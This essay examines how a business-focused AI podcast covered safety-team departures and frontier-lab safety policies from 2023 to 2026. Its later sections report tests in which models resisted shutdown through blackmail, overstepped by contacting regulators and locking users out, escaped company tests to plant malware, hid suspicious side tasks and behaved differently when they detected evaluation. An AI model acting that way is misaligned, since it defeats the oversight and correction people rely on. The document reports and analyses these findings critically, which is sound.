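# Mike Kaput and The Artificial Intelligence Show on AI lab safety news and safety team departures

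## The podcast, its two hosts and how it reports the news

*The Artificial Intelligence Show* is a weekly podcast in which Paul Roetzer and Mike Kaput discuss the week's AI news for people who work in marketing and business. Most of its listeners have no technical training. In 2023 it was called *The Marketing AI Show*, and by 1 December 2026 it had reached episode 255, according to its episode list. Most of its stories are about products, prices and jobs, but it also covers safety researchers resigning from AI companies, managers rewriting safety rules, and models doing things in tests that nobody intended.

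### The two hosts

Kaput is chief content officer of SmarterX and of Marketing AI Institute, which SmarterX owns. He works in content marketing, which uses articles and other material to attract customers. He has long worked with Roetzer. Marketing AI Institute's *About Mike Kaput* page lists an earlier marketing job at the first partner agency of HubSpot, a marketing-software company. Roetzer ran that agency and sold it in 2021, according to The Artificial Intelligence Show's *Meet Our Hosts* page. They co-wrote the book *Marketing Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Kaput has also written hundreds of articles and a beginner's guide to Bitcoin, according to Marketing AI Institute's *Mike Kaput* page.

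Neither host has a background in AI research. Roetzer studied journalism, and he admits that there are things he can't judge. When OpenAI announced new mathematical results in the summer of 2026, he told listeners that "you lean on people who know what they're talking about."

Many of Kaput's articles begin as conversations on the show. After two leading safety researchers left OpenAI in May 2024, he asked in a piece for Marketing AI Institute (2024) how worried readers should be, and said he got the answer from Roetzer on episode 98. Most of the argument in such pieces comes from quotations of Roetzer, but Kaput writes the framing between them, which makes it some of the better evidence of what he himself thinks. He also writes about a wide range of subjects. SmarterX's *Mike Kaput* page for January 2026 lists an article on OpenAI's search for someone to manage the risks of self-improving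 AI alongside others on prompt templates and change management.

### How an episode works

Roetzer explained in episode 98 that the hosts send each other links all week, sort them into "main topics" and "rapid fire", and prepare on Sunday night and Monday morning (Marketing AI Institute, 2024). The main topics, usually three, come first and get the long discussions. The rapid fire items are shorter, although by 2026 one could last six minutes.

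Within an item the division of labour hardly varies. Kaput reads a prepared summary, naming the outlets and companies it comes from, and ends on a question. Roetzer answers at length, often reading out passages from the documents. Kaput then adds a brief reaction or a follow-up. The Artificial Intelligence Show's episode 228, which the two recorded on 3 August 2026, gives an idea of the proportions. In its opening story, about AI agents that had broken out of company tests, Kaput spoke for three minutes, Roetzer for more than eleven, and Kaput again for about forty seconds. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction.)

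So listeners hear a lot of Roetzer's opinion and rather little of Kaput's, which tends to come out in how he words his questions and in those last few seconds. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview that he was not worried about jobs, Kaput remarked, "I don't know how much to believe him on that."

Each week the show also asks its audience a couple of questions in a poll called AI Pulse. In the summer of 2026, one question was how listeners' trust in AI companies had changed after OpenAI's models hacked a real company. Of those who answered, 38% said their trust had fallen somewhat, 17% said it had fallen significantly, and 36% reported no change. Roetzer warned that only "dozens of people" reply and told listeners not to read too much into the results.

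Besides the weekly news episodes, the company publishes question-and-answer sessions, quarterly reviews of trends, and interviews with businesses that use AI. Nearly all the safety coverage is in the news episodes.

### The business behind the show

The show's introduction promises to help "your business grow smarter by making AI approachable and actionable." The adverts in episode 228 give a fair picture of the audience. They promote courses and certificates for staff in marketing, sales, customer service, human resources, finance, operations, law and IT. SmarterX sells these one by one or through plans for individuals and companies. The adverts also promote MAICON, the company's annual conference in Cleveland, where Roetzer expected thousands of people that October. Kaput gives talks to companies, including the Financial Times, Vimeo and Vodafone, according to *Meet Our Hosts*. In 2023,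 AI vendors also sponsored episodes, including Jasper, whose writing software the Institute used.

Both hosts make their living from companies that adopt AI. This gives them a reason to play down the risks, since a listener who decided that AI was too dangerous to use would be a lost customer. But frightening news about how powerful AI has become is also a reason to sign up for a course. The incentive probably affects how alarming a story sounds less than it affects the lesson the hosts draw from it, which is seldom that a business should hold off on adopting AI.

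In episode 228, for example, Roetzer read out Anthropic's account of a model that, during a security test, had put malicious software on a public site where real computers downloaded it. He then asked listeners to imagine the same persistence applied safely to ordinary work, and complained that most organisations had no plans for such agents. This response to a security breach suits a company that sells AI training. But in the same answer he also wondered whether agents would respect the permissions that businesses set for them, which doesn't help the company sell courses.

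The show's slogan is "AI literacy for all," and Marketing AI Institute uses the phrase "the responsible application of AI" on its website. In episode 228, Roetzer told listeners that he and Kaput try to be as objective and neutral as they can about politics and that their personal beliefs are beside the point. He said some people write in because they wish he would take a more direct stance. This neutrality applies to parties and administrations, but he still gives opinions about AI. Minutes later, he defended Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, against critics who dismiss Amodei's warnings as a ploy to get favourable regulation.

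### The transcripts

The software Descript transcribes the recordings, and each transcript carries a notice that nobody has edited it. Errors are frequent, and some matter. In Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI Fires Sam Altman*, the transcript of episode 73, Roetzer appears to name Yann LeCun as co-leader of OpenAI's team for controlling superintelligence. The co-leader was Jan Leike. LeCun worked at Meta and is one of the best-known sceptics about superintelligence, so a reader who trusted the transcript would get the story almost backwards. In the transcript of episode 228, Roetzer seems to call something "evil" where the sense requires "equal".

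Two other faults make it harder to attribute views correctly. The speaker labels sometimes lag, so the last word of a question from Kaput appears under Roetzer's name. Roetzer also reads aloud a lot, and the software seldom adds quotation marks, so finding the original document is often the only way to tell his words from Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

### The ideas behind the stories

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental work. OpenAI's charter defines it more commercially, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," a definition Roetzer read out twice in episode 73. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than any human. There is no agreed test for AGI or superintelligence, which is one reason well-informed people can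 disagree about how close either is.

The companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, also publish safety policies, in which they set out the dangerous abilities they will look for in their models and the precautions they will take if they find them. Anthropic first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy is voluntary, as Roetzer told listeners in episode 228, and Anthropic has rewritten it several times.

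### OpenAI's promise of July 2023

Much of the show's later safety coverage goes back to a promise OpenAI made on 5 July 2023. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company wrote that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that it had no way to steer or control such a system. Control is difficult because developers train models partly by having people judge the answers, and people can no longer tell good answers from bad ones when the system is much smarter than they are.

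OpenAI planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to work on aligning smarter systems. To check the first such system, the team would use AI to help people evaluate work too hard for them to judge alone, and automated searches to look for bad behaviour and signs of trouble inside the model. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them.

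A new Superalignment team would lead this work under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist. The company gave itself four years and promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date." That covered only what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which would be a shrinking share of the total as the company grew. Even so, Fortune (2024) reported that the team never got that allocation, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024.

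The podcast covered the announcement as a rapid-fire item in episode 54, from July 2023. In Marketing AI Institute's transcript, the item runs four and a half minutes, between items on a research project on software that can use a web browser and a forthcoming Google model. The lead story that week was a data-analysis feature in ChatGPT. Kaput summarised the promise accurately, called superintelligence this decade "a pretty bold prediction," and asked Roetzer for context.

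Roetzer thought it significant that a scientist of Sutskever's standing was taking this on. After reading out OpenAI's line about human extinction, he joked that this was "a little light Tuesday conversation." He found superintelligence too abstract to discuss realistically and was not sure that anyone would ever need a solution. He did expect a lot of useful safety research along the way, which was, "I guess, a good thing." His reaction was reasonable for a business podcast in 2023, though hardly alarmed.

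### The firing of Sam Altman

Four months later, the show spent a whole episode on the subject. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, a board member, took part in the decision. By Monday, Sutskever had publicly expressed regret, Microsoft had offered Altman a job, and more than 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned as chief executive within the week. Mollman (2023) reported that he was still "a little bit in shock" in December.

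Roetzer recorded episode 73 alone on the Monday because Kaput was on holiday. He began by saying that nobody outside knew the board's reasons and that he had no interest in joining the speculation. He then spent about twenty minutes on OpenAI's founding documents, which was the most useful part of the episode. A nonprofit board controlled the company that sold ChatGPT, and the board's first duty was to humanity, ahead of investors. According to the employees' letter, the directors had said that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. Roetzer asked listeners to let that sink in. He also reread the Superalignment announcement aloud, without the jokes he had made the first time.

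Roetzer's predictions were less accurate. He thought OpenAI as people knew it was probably finished unless there was "some dramatic twist," which came within days. He ended by asking what Altman had seen. The day before the firing, Altman had said he was in the room when researchers pushed back "the veil of ignorance," and Roetzer wondered whether a breakthrough towards AGI had contributed to the board's decision. Yet he had already read out a statement from Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, that the board had not acted over any specific disagreement about safety.

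The following week, both hosts discussed the theory in episode 74. It was the first main topic and ran for about nineteen minutes, according to the programme notes for *The Latest Drama at OpenAI*. Kaput then wrote for Marketing AI Institute that the firing might have to do with "a huge, scary AI discovery." This was Q*, an OpenAI project that could reportedly solve maths problems it had not seen before. Reuters had reported that staff warned the board about a discovery, and The Information had reported that some safety researchers were alarmed. Roetzer linked the theory to Superalignment, a team OpenAI had announced one day before Noam Brown, a well-known researcher on reasoning, said he was joining the company. Roetzer inferred that a breakthrough earlier in 2023 had led to both the team and the hire.

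Two announcements in one week are weak evidence for that. Kaput's article even reproduces a post in which LeCun first asks people to ignore the "complete nonsense" about Q*, though Kaput cites it for LeCun's guess at what the project was. Kaput hedges honestly with "may" and "it sounds possible," but he sounds much more excited than he did about superintelligence in July. When Roetzer retold the story for new listeners in August 2026, he said simply that Sutskever had "come to not trust Sam," and left out the breakthrough.

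## May and June 2024: OpenAI's Superalignment team is dissolved

On 14 May 2024 Ilya Sutskever announced on X that he was leaving OpenAI after almost a decade. He had helped remove Altman six months earlier, but in his farewell he called the company's progress "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident it would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied just as warmly.

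Jan Leike, who ran the Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned at about the same time. He said on 17 May that he left because he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." OpenAI closed the team ten months after announcing it and moved its work into other research groups.

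### Episode 98

Roetzer and Kaput recorded episode 98 on Monday 20 May. They spent the first 23 minutes of discussion on Google's new products and the next ten on GPT-4o, a new OpenAI model that could hold a spoken conversation. They then discussed the resignations for nineteen minutes, according to the timestamps in Marketing AI Institute's transcript. Kaput spoke for about two and a half of those minutes. He introduced the story neutrally, remarked that people had left a lot unsaid about "the whole debacle," and asked Roetzer what it meant for the future.

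Roetzer began with the team's founding announcement and worked out that "this decade," OpenAI's date for superintelligence, left about five and a half years. Before turning to Leike's thread, he said it was unusual because people who left OpenAI never seemed to criticise it. He mentioned rumours of a non-disparagement clause under which they would lose their shares, including those they had already earned, if they did.

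He then read out nearly the whole thread and added a phrase. In the transcript, Leike appears to complain of a shortage of computing power "despite the fact that we were promised 20%." Those words are missing from Leike's post as Kaput reproduces it in his article for Marketing AI Institute, so they must be Roetzer's. OpenAI had made the promise, but Leike's public complaint was less specific than listeners would have thought.

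To show that not everyone shared Leike's alarm, Roetzer read out a reply from Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun thought it absurd to worry urgently about controlling AI smarter than people when nobody had "the beginning of a hint" of how to build a system that could outsmart a house cat. He compared it to someone in 1925 demanding a way to make long-haul jets safe. He said nobody could have done that before the turbojet existed, and that flying became safe through decades of work on real aircraft. He expected AI to become safe the same way.

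How much time there is to make AI safe depends largely on whether today's language models lead to human-level intelligence. In Marketing AI Institute's *The AI Show Episode 101*, recorded two weeks later, Roetzer explained that LeCun thinks they don't because they lack lasting memory and a grasp of the physical world, and can't really reason or plan. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, thinks they do understand things and will keep improving. If Hinton is right, there may not be decades to work on safety. The comparison with aircraft has another weakness, whoever is right. Engineers could learn from each crash and build a better plane, whereas the Superalignment team was worried about a system that people might be unable to correct once it had gone wrong.

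Roetzer didn't try to settle the question. He said that it "isn't binary" and that very smart people held opposing views. Kaput then said that several friends with no interest in AI had texted him about the story. They had seen only the headlines and were starting to think "some very doom and gloom thoughts." He added, "I'm not saying they're wrong to think that," but said that almost nobody outside the field had the context Roetzer had just provided. He treated the resignations partly as a story about public opinion and linked them to a possible backlash against AI.

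The longest part of the segment covered the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the building of ChatGPT. Patel suggested that models were already about as clever as people over short stretches but lacked the ability to stay on track through a long job. He asked what would stop them from being as good as a human colleague by the following year if training on longer tasks fixed that.

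Schulman expected some other shortcoming to turn up but couldn't say what. He agreed that it would be reasonable to plan for AGI very soon, though he later guessed it was two or three years away. When Patel asked what the plan was, Schulman talked about slowing down training and deployment, perhaps not training the next, smarter model, and coordinating with other companies. Patel then asked what everyone would be waiting for during a pause, and Schulman had no good answer.

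Roetzer's verdict was "Basically, no idea. Like, no plan." This is a little harsh, since pausing and coordinating are at least the start of a plan, and Schulman's job was refining models after their main training, not running the company's safety policy. But Patel had found a gap, because a pause only helps if somebody uses the time to solve the problem and can tell when they have solved it. OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team to do that work, as Roetzer pointed out, but had since dissolved it.

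Four days later, in Marketing AI Institute's *The AI Show Episode 99*, Roetzer recalled Schulman saying that we might be one breakthrough away from something "really going haywire." This was a stronger claim than any in the passages he had read out.

At the end of the segment, Roetzer said he had "no idea" whether LeCun or the people at OpenAI were right. But enough people who worked on AI every day expected AGI within two to four years, he said, that "we should probably be having all these conversations now." He also said OpenAI seemed to be moving its resources elsewhere. Kaput replied that two to four years was "literally no time at all" for what they were discussing, and called it "mind boggling."

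The hosts then moved on to Apple. About six minutes later, Kaput summarised a Senate report on AI and mentioned an analyst who approved of it for avoiding "existential risk lunacy." Neither host commented on the phrase, although they had just spent nineteen minutes discussing people who took that risk seriously.

### What Kaput wrote afterwards

In his article for Marketing AI Institute, Kaput summarised LeCun's objection in a sentence, then wrote that there seemed to be "cause for concern" that OpenAI was now less prepared for superintelligence, if it happens. He called Leike's message "a stark, serious final warning" and said that Schulman had appeared to dodge tough questions. On the podcast, Kaput never said whether he thought the departures had made OpenAI less safe.

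These are Kaput's own judgements, and they give the article a more worried tone than the conversation it came from. He also left out Roetzer's admission that he didn't know who was right, and ended with Roetzer's line about why the Superalignment team had existed.

The article makes one clear attribution error. Leike had told his former colleagues to "learn to feel the AGI," and Kaput credits Roetzer with explaining the phrase as refusing to forget how wild it is that AI can do what it does, and recognising that there is no obvious ceiling at human level. Roetzer was reading aloud a post by Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI, and had said so. Kaput's next sentence, about the moral obligation to shape AGI well, also follows Brundage. The error may have happened because the transcript has no quotation marks around the passage. A reader would mistake an insider's account of what OpenAI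 staff meant for a marketing executive's interpretation.

### The 20% of computing power

Later in episode 98, Kaput said that Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, was joining Anthropic as chief product officer. Roetzer saw the hire as part of a pattern, and said OpenAI was getting rid of the Superalignment team so that it could "get the 20 percent of compute back" and use it on products for businesses.

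Roetzer offered no source for this, and it was probably wrong. The next day, 21 May, Fortune reported that the team had never received its 20%, in which case there was nothing to get back. Roetzer couldn't have read that report, but he had read out Leike's complaint about computing power less than half an hour earlier. His broader point that OpenAI was putting products first still holds if Fortune was right. If anything, Fortune's account is worse for OpenAI, because in Roetzer's version the company had at least kept its promise for a while.

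Roetzer said Anthropic "was supposed to be the safety company," but he thought commercialisation and profits were coming ahead of safety there too. He called this natural, since the companies were burning through billions of dollars and businesses were willing to pay for AI. He acknowledged that the companies would keep doing safety work.

Krieger's appointment is weak evidence that Anthropic's priorities had changed. Within two weeks, Leike joined Anthropic to lead a new superalignment team, which is evidence against a change. He had just left OpenAI because he thought it put products before safety, and he evidently didn't think Anthropic did the same.

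Kaput mentioned Jan Leike's move to Anthropic only briefly in episode 101, in a long list of product news, between an update to Anthropic's Claude and IBM's annual conference. When he asked Roetzer what stood out, Roetzer chose OpenAI's robotics team, Claude's new ability to use other software, and an app that generates television shows. Marketing AI Institute's transcript mistakenly names Yann LeCun as the man Anthropic hired.

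### The non-disparagement clause

Episode 98 treated the clause as a rumour. It had been confirmed by the time the hosts recorded episode 99 on 24 May, and Roetzer told the story in less than a minute. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise OpenAI or admit that the agreement existed. Otherwise they could lose share options they had already earned, worth millions of dollars in some cases. Roetzer added that Altman said he hadn't known about this, but that documents with his signature on them then came out.

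The terms were as severe as Roetzer described them. US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) wrote in a letter to Altman that the clauses restricted former employees for life and put all their vested equity at risk. One employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and risked losing nearly $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, an organisation concerned with AI whistleblowers.

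The show covered the confirmation only in a segment on Scarlett Johansson, who had complained that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like her. Roetzer listed the clause with the voice, the training data for OpenAI's video model and the end of the Superalignment team. He called them "bad PR choices, bad business choices" by a company that was asking society for a great deal of trust.

I think this understates the clause's importance. Imitating an actress's voice is embarrassing, but a ban on criticism affects what outsiders can know about safety at OpenAI. Much of that knowledge comes from people who leave, and the clause gave them a strong reason not to criticize the company. Roetzer had recognized this on 20 May, when he explained why Leike's thread was unusual.

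Kaput didn't comment on the clause, but he said the voice affair "feels really shady." He also said he had expected more of the people commenting on Roetzer's LinkedIn post to excuse OpenAI by saying that innovation is messy. Many were hostile instead, and he wondered again about a wider backlash.

He was more direct about safety research later in the episode. When he introduced Anthropic's research on how language models work internally, he said it was "helpful and sometimes scary" to remember that nobody fully understands them. He then described a new Google DeepMind policy for testing models for dangerous abilities, such as acquiring resources and running copies of themselves. He said it sounded "a little sci fi" but was "actually quite critical" to the future of AI.

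Roetzer agreed that there was a "non zero chance" of significant risks to society from current or coming models. He welcomed the policy but wanted common standards, because he thought one reckless company could make every other company's policy useless. Until then, he said, "we have no choice but to trust" the five to seven companies able to build the biggest models.

### Toner's charges and the new safety committee

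The hosts also discussed trust in the first main topic of episode 101, which they recorded on 3 June. OpenAI had begun training its next frontier model and had set up a Safety and Security Committee, which had 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Kaput named Altman and three other directors as members.

Roetzer thought the committee "probably isn't that relevant." He said OpenAI had closed the Superalignment team and had to do something to keep regulators away, and he expected the company to keep favouring growth as long as Altman ran it. He was more impressed a month later, in Marketing AI Institute's *The AI Show Episode 103*, when Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined both the board and the committee. His reasons concerned protecting the models from theft and getting on with the government. He said nothing about whether the committee could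 stop an unsafe release.

Meanwhile two of the directors who had left after Altman's firing were speaking out. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley argued in The Economist that governments should regulate AI companies because the companies couldn't regulate themselves. Toner also gave an interview in which she accused Altman of "outright lying" to the board in some cases. As Kaput summarised it, she said that:

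- the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter
- Altman hadn't told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund
- he had misled the board about the company's formal safety processes.

Roetzer's first thought on hearing about ChatGPT was that it explained the firing. He then considered a more innocent explanation. OpenAI's leaders saw ChatGPT as a small research project, and it ran on a model the board already knew about, so they may not have thought there was anything to report. Altman had since said the same in an interview, though that isn't independent evidence. The explanation is plausible, since hardly anybody predicted how popular ChatGPT would be. Roetzer still suspected that the episode showed how little the leaders thought of their board.

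This answers only one of the three charges, and the least serious. Roetzer said he wouldn't get into specifics on the others, including the one about safety processes, which matters most for judging whether OpenAI can be trusted with powerful AI. But he also spent several minutes on a Wall Street Journal report about Altman's investments in companies that might do business with OpenAI, and said he could see why a cautious board had fallen out with such an aggressive dealmaker.

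Kaput then asked how confident they were that OpenAI would "safely usher in this next wave of powerful AI." Roetzer said he had no idea, but if forced to give a percentage, he would be "in the middle." He said the companies would have their safety committees and research, but would race to build the most powerful models they could until someone stopped them. Whether or not listeners trusted these companies, he said, they were "who we've got, and it's not going to change."

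The producers put that line at the start of the episode. It's a fair description of the market in June 2024, but it is oddly resigned, given that Kaput had just mentioned two former directors who wanted governments to step in. Roetzer didn't discuss their proposal. In episode 99 he had said that he wasn't a "massive advocate" of federal regulation and that he had little confidence in state legislators' understanding of the technology. That leaves few people who could set the common standards he wanted. Kaput didn't press him and moved on to the next topic, jobs.

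### Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast

A week later, the show spent eighteen minutes on Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former member of the Superalignment team. OpenAI had fired him in April for allegedly leaking confidential information. He said he had only shared a safety document with outside researchers, after checking that it contained nothing sensitive. In June he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays more than 150 pages long. The essays were the second main topic of Marketing AI Institute's *The AI Show Episode 102*, after Apple's developer conference.

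Aschenbrenner argued that steady growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student, and that another jump of the same size would make AGI "strikingly plausible" by 2027. He thought huge numbers of AGIs could then take over AI research and squeeze a decade of progress into a year, which would lead to superintelligence by 2030. He considered controlling such systems an unsolved but solvable problem, and warned that failure could be catastrophic.

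Kaput called the topic "a little bit of a weird one, but a very important one." He was halfway through the essays and said they seemed "really, really good." He responded "So, you know, that's fun" to the prediction that a race with China could end in all-out war.

Roetzer went further than he had in May. He first said that even a 30% chance that Aschenbrenner was right would be enough to act on, then settled on "at least a 50 50 chance." He said he didn't disagree with any of it because everything was plausible if the trends held. That is a much weaker claim than even odds, and he gave no other reason for the number. He also cited the apparent agreement among researchers at several companies. Kaput mentioned, as a "fun fact," that an Anthropic employee whose essay on the end of work they had discussed the week before had also advised Aschenbrenner. The people who agreed were often talking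 to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Roetzer wanted the US government to respond by spending trillions of dollars on data centres, energy and chips, in an effort bigger than the Apollo programme. He read out Aschenbrenner's warning about control but proposed nothing to address it. Three weeks earlier he had been dismayed that OpenAI had no plan for early AGI. If the odds are even and nobody knows how to control such a system, building it faster makes the lack of a plan a bigger problem.

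### The letter the show left out

On 4 June, between episodes 101 and 102, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024). According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), the signatories wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and wanted more openness and better protection for whistleblowers.

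A week after the letter came out, neither host mentioned it in episode 102, which covered topics including a video-editing assistant and a McDonald's advert. They then took two weeks off. The 28 items listed in the programme for episode 103, recorded on 1 July, don't include the letter.

The most likely explanation is that Apple's conference dominated episode 102 and the letter was old news by July. But the blogger Zvi covered Aschenbrenner's firing, the letter and the non-disparagement agreements together in *OpenAI #8*, and they belong together because all three concern what employees can safely tell the public. The podcast's audience heard a lot about Aschenbrenner's forecast and much less about that issue.

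Episode 103 covered Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, which would do research and had no plans to sell anything in the near term. Kaput noted that Sutskever compared his idea of safety to nuclear safety, rather than the content moderation that technology companies often mean by the word, and asked how likely Sutskever was to succeed. Roetzer talked mostly about money. He guessed that Sutskever might initially raise one or two billion dollars, possibly with help from governments, and that the public wouldn't hear much from him for a while.

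## July 2024 to March 2026: more departures and Anthropic's rewritten safety policy

Safety researchers kept leaving OpenAI after the Superalignment team closed. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that by August 2024 nearly half the staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left. This is his own estimate, and he had also left the company and was already criticizing it publicly.

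Several senior executives left that autumn. The episode listing for Marketing AI Institute's *The Artificial Intelligence Show* advertises "shocking executive departures and reports of internal chaos" alongside a new ChatGPT voice feature, an essay by Altman and Meta's annual conference.

### Miles Brundage's warning

Brundage, whose explanation of "feel the AGI" Kaput had credited to Roetzer in May, left OpenAI in October 2024 after six years. He had been its senior adviser for AGI readiness and had helped set up its programme of outside testers. In his parting post he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI, and that the world wasn't ready either. His departure was a main topic of episode 121 on 29 October, according to Marketing AI Institute's listing for the show.

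The article that followed, Marketing AI Institute's *Neither OpenAI Nor Any Other Frontier Lab Is Ready*, is probably Kaput's, since the writer says "I spoke with" Roetzer on the show. It fairly reports that Brundage left because he found it hard to publish research at a big AI company and thought he couldn't be an impartial voice on policy while working for one. The writer then says the departure highlights the biggest problem in preparing for advanced AI, "a lack of urgency." Roetzer, whom the article quotes, agrees. He says people assume somebody will figure it out, and that nobody should count on the AI companies having done so.

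Brundage had immediately qualified his warning. He didn't think OpenAI's leaders would dispute it, and he said that being ready now was a different question from being on track to be ready in time. The article leaves out these qualifications and the news that OpenAI was breaking up his AGI Readiness team and moving its members elsewhere, five months after doing the same to Superalignment. The team's breakup revealed more about OpenAI than any other part of the story, while "urgency" is a vaguer complaint that a reader could address by signing up for a course.

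### How Anthropic's policy works

By 2025 the show's safety coverage had moved towards Anthropic, which publishes a lot about what its models do wrong. Much of this coverage is about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

The original RSP is a set of if-then rules. Anthropic names abilities that would make a model much more dangerous, which it calls capability thresholds, and tests new frontier models for them. If a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic must have a matching set of safeguards in place, called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft. Others stop customers from misusing the model.

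When the policy came out in September 2023, the large models of the time were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models with significantly higher risks, such as one that could give real help to someone making biological weapons. ASL-4 was still speculative, and Anthropic promised to define its tests for that level before training any ASL-3 model. One of the later thresholds is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, which matters because a model with that ability might speed up the development of its successors.

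The rules had force because Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. This meant it might have to stop while its competitors carried on.

OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework, which Kaput had introduced in episode 99. The hosts mentioned neither when they discussed Anthropic's safety findings in episodes 149 and 197. Listeners therefore heard about failings that Anthropic had itself published, with little to compare them to.

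### Claude Opus 4 in episode 149

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The hosts discussed the model for about ten minutes in episode 149, recorded on 23 May, after spending fourteen minutes on Google's new products. In Marketing AI Institute's transcript, Kaput started with the model's coding skills, then turned to "some real concerns." He said that in tests the model had tried to blackmail engineers who were going to shut it down, and had made a novice significantly better at planning to produce a biological weapon. He noted that these were controlled experiments and asked about the implications of something this powerful.

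Neither host described the blackmail test. Anthropic had given the model a fictional office job and emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The scenario was designed to leave the model little choice except to blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. The result is still worrying, because the model could have accepted. But it is evidence of what Claude might do when it has few options, and much weaker evidence of how often it would be in that situation.

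Roetzer was more interested in the safeguards. He said Anthropic had only "patched the abilities", which didn't mean the model lacked them. Words like "limit" and "harder" didn't reassure him about a model that, as he understood it, Anthropic thought had reached a new threshold of danger. He was right about patching, because filters block dangerous answers but leave the knowledge in the model. But Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 was over the threshold. It had added the stricter safeguards as a precaution because it couldn't yet rule that out. Roetzer read out Anthropic's statement saying this nine months later, in episode 197.

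A post by Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, troubled Roetzer most. Bowman had written that if Claude thought a user was doing something egregiously immoral, such as faking data in a drug trial, it would contact the press and regulators and try to lock the user out. He deleted the post and explained that this happened only in tests where the model had unusual instructions and unusually free access to tools. Roetzer read out the explanation too, but still warned listeners that they had no assurance Claude wouldn't do "some crazy stuff" with their work accounts.

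Kaput said that as a business customer he would have "serious pause." Roetzer had already messaged his chief operating officer that morning to make sure nobody connected Claude to anything they shouldn't. This is a rare case of the hosts telling businesses to hold back, and of Roetzer following his own advice. His company could act on this danger, which may be why it got a more practical response than the weapons finding did.

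Kaput ended the episode with a listener's question about what anyone was doing to ensure that humans could shut down a rogue AI. He apologised for the gloomy choice but said it was topical. Roetzer answered that a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI had recently done with one that was "being weird", but that nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. He hoped courts might slow companies down by making them liable for harm.

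That is a good answer about recalling a faulty product, but the listener was asking about a system that resists, and the blackmail test was a small example of one. On systems that resist, Roetzer mentioned models that take on their own goals and copy themselves, called it "the sci-fi thing", and said he didn't know.

### The sabotage report in episode 197

The hosts had planned to skip a week in February 2026, but they got up early on Thursday the 12th to record episode 197 because an essay comparing the moment to the weeks before Covid had gone viral. Their next main topic was Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which they discussed for more than nineteen minutes, according to the timestamps in SmarterX's *The AI Show Episode 197*.

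Sabotage here means harm that a model does without a person directing it. Kaput reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at slipping suspicious side tasks into ordinary work unnoticed. It had also given limited help with chemical weapons when testers pushed it, and changed its behaviour when it detected a test. Anthropic still judged the risk "very low, but not negligible" and saw no sign of dangerous hidden goals.

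Kaput was not convinced. If a model deceives people and takes unauthorised actions without meaning to, he asked, "does this distinction actually matter?" He also asked how anyone could know that the tests were working.

These were his best questions in the episodes from this period. The distinction probably matters. A model that oversteps because it puts too much weight on finishing a job should do so fairly often, which gives its developers a chance to notice and correct it, while a model with a hidden goal might behave well until misbehaving would advance that goal. But developers have to tell the two apart by testing, and this model acted differently when it detected a test.

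Roetzer never properly answered Kaput's question about hidden goals. He replied that Anthropic had settled the matter with "an informal poll of 16 employees", and insisted that he wasn't joking, but the poll was about a different question. As he explained later in the segment, Anthropic had asked 16 staff whether Opus 4.6, with better tools around it, could be turned into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and none of them thought it could.

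The decision rested mainly on the survey because the model did so well on Anthropic's automated tests for this threshold that they had become nearly useless. The researchers surveyed estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, but said it still couldn't manage a week-long task by itself or judge the company's priorities. Roetzer called relying on their opinion "crazy and terrifying." Kaput pointed out that the researchers had a reason to say no, since they were being asked whether a machine could do a researcher's job.

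Then he suggested another motive. "I don't wanna be a conspiracy theorist," he said, but any company that announced it had reached ASL-4 could expect the government to try to nationalise it. Roetzer thought money was the bigger obstacle. "The second you admit we have to stop training, you're cooked," he said. Anthropic was closing a $20 billion funding round and planning to go public, and he thought it couldn't do either while telling investors it might have to stop training in June.

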